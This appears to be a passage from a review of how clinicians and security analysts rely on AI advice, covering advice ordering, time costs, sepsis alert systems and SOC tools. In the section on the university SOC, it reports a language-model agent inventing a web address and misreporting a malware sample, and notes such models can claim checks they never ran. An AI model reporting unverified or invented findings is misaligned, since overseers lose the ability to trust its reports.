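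People do sometimes follow late advice, however. The students in Wuhan who first chose the wrong drug moved most of their points to the right one after good advice, even without an explanation. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that 185 medical students ranked diagnoses more accurately after consulting a chatbot than before. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the 14 physicians in the human-first group who asked the AI nothing further all still changed an answer.

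One argument for having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice is that showing the advice first might cause over-reliance, but the evidence for this is also weak. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports cognitive forcing in general. Xu and colleagues found that people deferred more to the AI when its advice came first, but couldn't rule out chance.

Both sides could be right, because the better order depends on who is usually right when the operator and the AI disagree. Suppose an operator who sees the AI's answer first ends up with that answer in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. If she gives her own answer first, she ends up with the AI's answer in 60% and 30% of them, respectively.

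| Disagreements | Net gain, AI-first | Net gain, human-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 20, wrong in 10 | 16 − 5 = 11 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| AI right in 10, wrong in 20 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

AI-first does better in the first row and human-first does better in the second. If giving up a right answer does three times as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one, human-first also does better in the first row, by 3 to 1. If attackers have just found a way around the model, a SOC may move from the first row to the second without knowing it.

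Human-first has one further advantage, which is that it records the first answers needed to calculate RAIR and RSR.

### What the extra seconds buy

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case in the human-first group and 631 in the AI-first group, but the difference could be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all in the human-first group, widened the gap from 57 to 92 seconds and made it significant. Using a language model can by itself add or save time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial in which GPT-4 added about 119 seconds to each treatment decision, while *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a diagnostic trial in which physicians with a model were slightly but not significantly faster.

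A minute is a much larger share of a two-minute alert than of an 11-minute case. The table shows what each delay would total per day under three invented workloads.

| Extra time per decision | 20 patients | 100 scans | 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds (the wait in the meal experiment) | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 57 seconds (human-first instead of AI-first) | 19 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 15 hours 50 minutes |

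Whether that time is well spent depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a 30-second wait cuts over-reliance by 16 points, roughly as it did with lay people and meals. If the AI is wrong on 5 of the 100 scans, the wait prevents 0.8 errors a day, with about an hour of waiting for each error prevented. Most hospitals would accept that if the error is a missed cancer. If the AI is wrong on one of the 1,000 alerts, the wait prevents about one error every six days, with 52 hours of waiting for each. An analyst could probably find more attacks by using those hours for something else.

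Requiring a wait only on selected alerts takes less time per error prevented. If the SOC can identify 50 alerts that contain half of the AI's errors, a wait on those alone takes 25 minutes a day, or about five hours per error prevented. It also limits how often people reject correct advice after being made to stop and think. Cases could be selected using the traffic light tested by Qazi and colleagues, the value of the machine involved, or the AI's poor record on a particular kind of nodule.

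Requiring extra effort from clinicians or analysts is hardest to justify when delay does harm, as with a suspected stroke, or when they have no further evidence to consult. It makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse and that a few more seconds could change, such as discharging a patient when an old scan is available for comparison, or closing an alert when the vendor's server list is one click away.

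## Observation of AI in working hospitals and security centres

Researchers who observe hospitals and security centres can record when a nurse or an analyst leaves an alert unread, skips the explanation or stops opening the tool. Experiments normally miss these choices because participants have to look at the AI's output and give an answer. But observers often don't know whether the AI was right, and without knowing this they can't tell over-reliance from good judgement.

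### A sepsis score without reasons

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. An early warning system at Duke University's hospital could interrupt staff more than 100 times a day about a single high-risk patient, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, the successor they built for the emergency department.

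A deep-learning model recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team follows the scores on a tablet and phones the emergency physician about every patient marked as high-risk or as already meeting the criteria for sepsis. The physician, who never sees the display, decides whether to treat.

The Sepsis Watch team chose not to explain the model's scores because experts who review the same cases often disagree about which patients have sepsis, and American regulators promote the same treatment steps whatever the cause of the sepsis. Sendak and colleagues also compare the model to blood tests, which physicians use without knowing exactly how they work. But regulators check that those tests are reliable, so the team had to provide an equivalent check for Sepsis Watch.

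The project team tested the model on the hospital's own patients and ran it silently for three months before launch. They trained the nurses one to one and presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings. In a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, they also warned that the model gives no reasons for a high score and that nobody had tested it in intensive care.

An anthropologist with separate funding interviewed 27 people and observed the work for more than 30 hours. Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first but adjusted over time. The mental-model account predicts this kind of learning, which an hour-long experiment can't capture. However, Sendak and colleagues give no figures for the adjustment, and they were assessing their own product.

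Before phoning, the nurses also began to open the patient's record and prepare for the physician's questions, a step the designers hadn't planned. In effect, they wrote their own explanation from the record instead of the model. A nurse might mention a fever and a fast pulse when the score had risen for some other reason. Her account would be plausible but not faithful to the model, though the physician could check it at the bedside. The nurse would learn little from it about when the model fails.

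*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a later interview study, reports that the designers replaced the numerical risk score with three colours to reduce mental effort. The colours may also have kept physicians from mistaking the score for a probability and trusting it far too much. The system showed patients in red at a score of 60%, but only about 20% of the patients above that threshold had sepsis.

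### Stars that clinicians had little time to study

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, does explain its alerts. Its alert page lists the measurements the model uses and puts a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value in turn with the average for all patients and calculating how much the predicted risk changes. Like the removal tests, this method can miss two abnormal results when either one alone would be enough to raise the alarm.

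Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a community hospital. Most couldn't say how TREWS differed from the simpler alert it replaced, and some wrongly believed it just checked whether values had crossed fixed limits. The clinicians didn't expect understanding the logic of a particular alert to change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the stars.

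These clinicians had come to trust TREWS by seeing how it behaved with different patients. They also relied on colleagues' recommendations, studies of its accuracy, and answers from its developers. To judge an individual alert, they relied most on examining the patient. The developers had set TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, because physicians may reject a warning about a patient who still looks well. Alerts therefore came somewhat later, but staff could verify them.

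In other interviews, clinicians have asked to see the main factors behind a prediction, but the clinicians here had them and made little use of them. This may be because a starred lactate result only repeats a number already in the record, whereas an examination can reveal information the model doesn't have. The stars may also have been easy to miss on a crowded page in a busy ward.

The physicians said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not "sway" them. Experiments give reason to doubt this, because physicians in them have followed wrong advice even when they thought poorly of its source. Some interviewees also worried about over-reliance, mainly by their colleagues.

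### When dismissing an alert is the right decision

Nobody can judge a hospital's staff by their override rate alone. In an invented example, two emergency departments each receive 100 sepsis alerts, of which 20 are right, and each acts on 30:

| | Right alerts acted on, out of 20 | Wrong alerts acted on, out of 80 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 18 | 12 | 70% |
| Department B | 6 | 24 | 70% |

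Department A misses two patients with sepsis. Department B misses 14, which is no better than its staff would do by picking alerts at random. A manager who saw only the last column might order both departments to follow the AI more often.

TREWS is one of the few deployed systems for which we can estimate such a table. Over two years at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues report that staff entered an evaluation for 89% of these and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the ones they evaluated. Researchers later applied a standard definition of sepsis to the patients' records, and their totals give roughly these numbers:

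| Later classification | Staff confirmed sepsis | Staff did not confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,400 | 2,200 |
| No sepsis | 5,300 | 15,400 |

Staff confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about 25% of the others, so they could tell the two groups apart to some extent. The 2,200 unconfirmed alerts for patients with sepsis could be cases of under-reliance, and the 5,300 confirmed alerts for patients without sepsis could be cases of over-reliance. If so, about half of all confirmations were mistakes.

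It would be too harsh to judge physicians' responses to the alerts only by whether the patient was later classified as having sepsis. A physician may have correctly dismissed an alert at noon for a patient who developed sepsis that night. Another may have confirmed sepsis in a patient who didn't meet the definition applied later, which is quite possible when experts disagree about the diagnosis. We also can't calculate RAIR or RSR, because the software didn't record what physicians thought before the alert.

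Patterns across many alerts are easier to interpret than single dismissals. Staff were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with sepsis who lacked its typical symptoms, as a sensible physician might. They also dismissed more alerts during evening and night shifts, even after researchers adjusted for the patients' condition. The time of day doesn't make an alert less accurate, so this second pattern suggests that workload or tiredness led to mistakes.

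The link between following an alert and the patient's outcome is also hard to interpret. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours than when they did not. But the clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have responded fastest when patients had clear symptoms or when they had time to give good care in general. Researchers can only partly adjust for such differences.

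Staff responded far less often to the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. They had good reason to doubt the model, because an independent validation cited in the intensive-care review found that only 12% of its warnings were right and that it detected only a third of cases. The low response rate is therefore not clear evidence of severe under-reliance, though the figures can't show whether the alerts staff acknowledged were the correct ones.

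The same model's reported success rate fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Its predictions had partly depended on signs that clinicians already suspected infection. If a physician's order for the test raises the score and she then agrees with the alert, the hospital will record this as adherence, although the alert mostly reflects her own opinion.

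### An explanation tool that analysts seldom opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest observation of a conventional explanation tool in security. The researchers worked with a team of 11 analysts who decided whether flagged files, such as PDFs, were malicious. The analysts already saw an AI model's verdict. The researchers added a SHAP chart, with red bars for features that pointed to malware and green bars for those that pointed to a harmless file, and logged clicks and mouse movements before and after adding it.

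Analysts seldom used the chart, and their decisions did not become more accurate. The chart's location probably contributed, because analysts worked mainly in an incident-tracking system that displayed the verdict, but they had to open a separate file-scanning program to see the chart. The features were also hard to relate to what a file does. Since automatic tools had already handled the easy files, analysts mostly saw difficult ones, often with conflicting verdicts from several detectors.

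The deployment failed, but this is weak evidence that the explanations themselves were useless. If analysts had opened the chart for one alert in ten and become ten percentage points more accurate on those alerts, their overall accuracy would have risen by one percentage point, which is too small a change to detect with 11 analysts.

In the team's earlier experiment, which also included people from outside security, participants tended to agree with the model regardless of what the explanation tool displayed. If the analysts also accepted most verdicts without question, they would have had little reason to open a second program. Alternatively, they may have ignored the chart because they had better evidence elsewhere. The survey might have distinguished these possibilities, but it almost failed because analysts were too busy to fill it in.

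### Screenshots in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, September 2026) describes a tool that analysts used much more. The team spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. They built the Companion, an AI agent that investigates a ticket by looking up addresses, machines and users in the SOC's own systems and on outside services. It then drafts a closing report with a verdict, a recommendation and the supporting evidence. The Companion can read data but can't change it.

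Analysts other than the researchers used the Companion, a language-model tool, for only three tickets in its first four weeks. It reported its lookup results as text. The results were accurate, but analysts doubted them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. A language model can write that a website's reputation is clean without having checked, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether it did. At the end of May, the researchers made the software take a screenshot, which the language model could not alter, of each page it consulted. Analysts used the Companion for another 105 tickets by the end of July, and for almost half of all the security operations centre's tickets in the last four weeks.

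Banstola and colleagues conclude that verifiability was the key to adoption. Their account fits the verification theory, since glancing at a screenshot is much quicker than running a new search. But analysts had always attached such screenshots to their closing reports, and reviewers expected them, so the new version also saved analysts work. The record would be the same whether an analyst studied each screenshot or pasted them all in without looking.

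Screenshots can also confirm the facts behind a verdict without showing that the verdict is right. In seven tickets, the Companion called an event malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Five of these disagreements were about how much a clean reputation should count against a detection rule's warning. Both sides had the same facts but drew different conclusions. Genuine citations likewise made wrong medical answers persuasive, because the evidence was real even though the conclusion was wrong.

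Six analysts contributed the 108 tickets, though three of them account for 100. They reused at least some of the Companion's text in 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. A study that measured reliance by the text people copied would have overestimated how often they agreed with the AI. The paper's totals also imply how each type of verdict fared:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
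|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Banstola and colleagues consider these results reassuring, because analysts changed verdicts and caught several mistakes. In one ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious-looking web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. In another, an alert mentioned a malware sample only as background, but the Companion treated the sample as though it had been found on the university's machine.

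The first row is less reassuring because analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. These may all have been right, but nobody investigated the tickets again without the AI. In the phishing trial, wrong verdicts did the most harm when they cleared an attack, and an analyst who often corrects false alarms could still accept such a verdict. One analyst estimated that a usual ticket takes 15 minutes, so checking all 38 manually would take less than ten hours. Even if this check found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%.

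The second row shows that analysts used information the Companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign, 15 concerned the same kind of connection. It can hide an attacker's traffic, but students at the university often set it up for their own projects. Dismissing these tickets was reasonable, though an attacker who used the same service would benefit from that habit.

In 26 tickets, analysts also removed the Companion's statements of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have resolved the uncertainty using their own knowledge, but a colleague who reads the report later can't tell whether they did. A model trained on such reports would learn from a record that looks more certain than the evidence.

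Analysts rarely questioned the Companion directly, sending a follow-up message in only 17 tickets. They asked for raw evidence in six and for an explanation in one, although one analyst had said in an interview that they would need to see how it reached its conclusions. Analysts could already read its reasoning and searches on the screen, so they may have been interested in these without needing to ask.

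The Companion was not an official tool, and analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the analysts cautious. The SOC also gave access only to its more experienced staff, partly so that they would notice errors. If managers approved the tool for everyone, analysts might reasonably assume that somebody had checked it and check it less themselves. Dependence was already growing without approval. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said they didn't work tickets without it.

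### Assistants that analysts can ask for help

Two other long studies observed language models that mostly help with parts of an investigation instead of giving a verdict. For *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues spent six months in a company's SOC and developed several tools with its analysts. One tool writes searches in the security software's query language, which analysts found difficult.

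An analyst can run such a search and look at the results, so she doesn't need to rely on the model's account of what happened. One analyst said the tool helped them collect more evidence before deciding and reduced the need to question employees. A search that runs without errors can still mislead her if it leaves out the relevant logs, because an empty result then looks like proof that nothing happened. Analysts initially didn't know what data the tools could access, which would have made such omissions harder to notice. The researchers changed the interface in response.

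A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they contacted said the tools were still in use. Hahn and colleagues didn't measure how often the tools were wrong or how often analysts rejected their output. They had little to compare with the answers from the tool that analyses the causes of incidents, because the company wrote formal reports only after severe incidents and the SOC often had no agreed account of what had caused less severe ones.

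Banstola and colleagues also summarise a study by Singh and colleagues, who collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. Analysts mostly asked it to interpret technical data or improve their writing, and made decisions themselves. They averaged about seven queries each per month, so most of them can't have used the model for every alert.

Analysts who ask an AI only to help interpret evidence can still rely on it too much. If a model describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst may decide to dismiss the alert because of that description, even though she never asked the model for a verdict. Query logs record her question and the answer, but not whether she believed it. To count such errors, researchers would have to link each query to the final decision on the alert and to what actually happened.

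### Loss of trust after an error

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies of clinicians and AI published between January 2015 and October 2025, most of them about diagnosis. Only 11 were designed to study implementation. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, some of which used more than one method, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and six compared trust with whether the AI was right.

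In the review, some clinicians trusted the AI too much and accepted wrong recommendations, especially under time pressure or when an explanation was very reassuring. Others trusted it too little, dismissing alerts or being reluctant to use it at all. Some studies also found that trust collapsed after clinicians saw the AI make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected.

Whether such a collapse in trust is reasonable depends on what the clinician expected and the kind of mistake. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a clinician who uses it for 20 patients has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error. A clinician who knew this beforehand learns almost nothing from the first error, but one who had heard that the AI was nearly perfect has good reason to reconsider. A strange mistake can also reveal more than an ordinary one, as when the sleep model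 marked a sleep interruption in a patient who was awake.

A hospital's records can make a loss of trust look like an improvement. For example, if ten physicians see equal numbers of alerts, and four follow 20% of them while six follow 70%, the average is 50%. If the first four then stop opening alerts and the hospital counts only opened ones, the average rises to 70%. A manager might conclude that trust had grown, although four physicians had abandoned the tool. Interviews with current users would also leave out those four.

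Strong and colleagues report that about 86% of all the studies had positive results, but warn against treating this as a measure of effectiveness, since a positive result could mean only that users liked the system. Of the 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better understanding or accuracy and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven studies found both.

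### How the workplace compares with the experiments

The deployments support several experimental findings. Operators seem to give more weight to evidence they can check, such as a patient at the bedside or a screenshot from an outside service, than to explanations of the model. They also show little interest in feature scores. Users of both TREWS and the malware tool made little use of the explanations available to them, which an experiment cannot observe if it shows everyone the explanation. Text explanations could therefore have a smaller effect in a hospital than in a trial, or a larger one if tired staff read only the conclusion and the first plausible sentence.

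Clinicians confirmed sepsis in patients who didn't meet the later definition, and analysts in the university SOC accepted every benign verdict. Both findings are consistent with over-reliance, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment with planted errors. Clinicians at Duke recovered from their early over-trust, which is encouraging, but we don't know whether SOC analysts would do the same, since they seldom learn that they wrongly dismissed an attack.

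These observations don't show whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Sepsis Watch gave no explanations and TREWS gave them as stars for every alert, but the two systems also differed in their models, their staff and how an alert reached the physician. The malware study compared the same team before and after it received the chart, and too few people opened the chart to judge its effect. The studies also don't show how clinicians respond over months to fluent written rationales, or whether junior staff learn to recognise a tool's errors as quickly as senior staff do.

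A hospital could answer the first question without interrupting anyone's work by hiding TREWS's stars for a random half of alerts. Staff already press buttons to confirm or dismiss sepsis, so their responses would show the effect. With as many alerts as in those two years, each half would include about 3,800 evaluated patients with sepsis, enough to detect a change of roughly three percentage points in how often staff confirmed a correct alert. Because more patients did not have sepsis, the hospital could detect an even smaller change in how often staff accepted a wrong alert.
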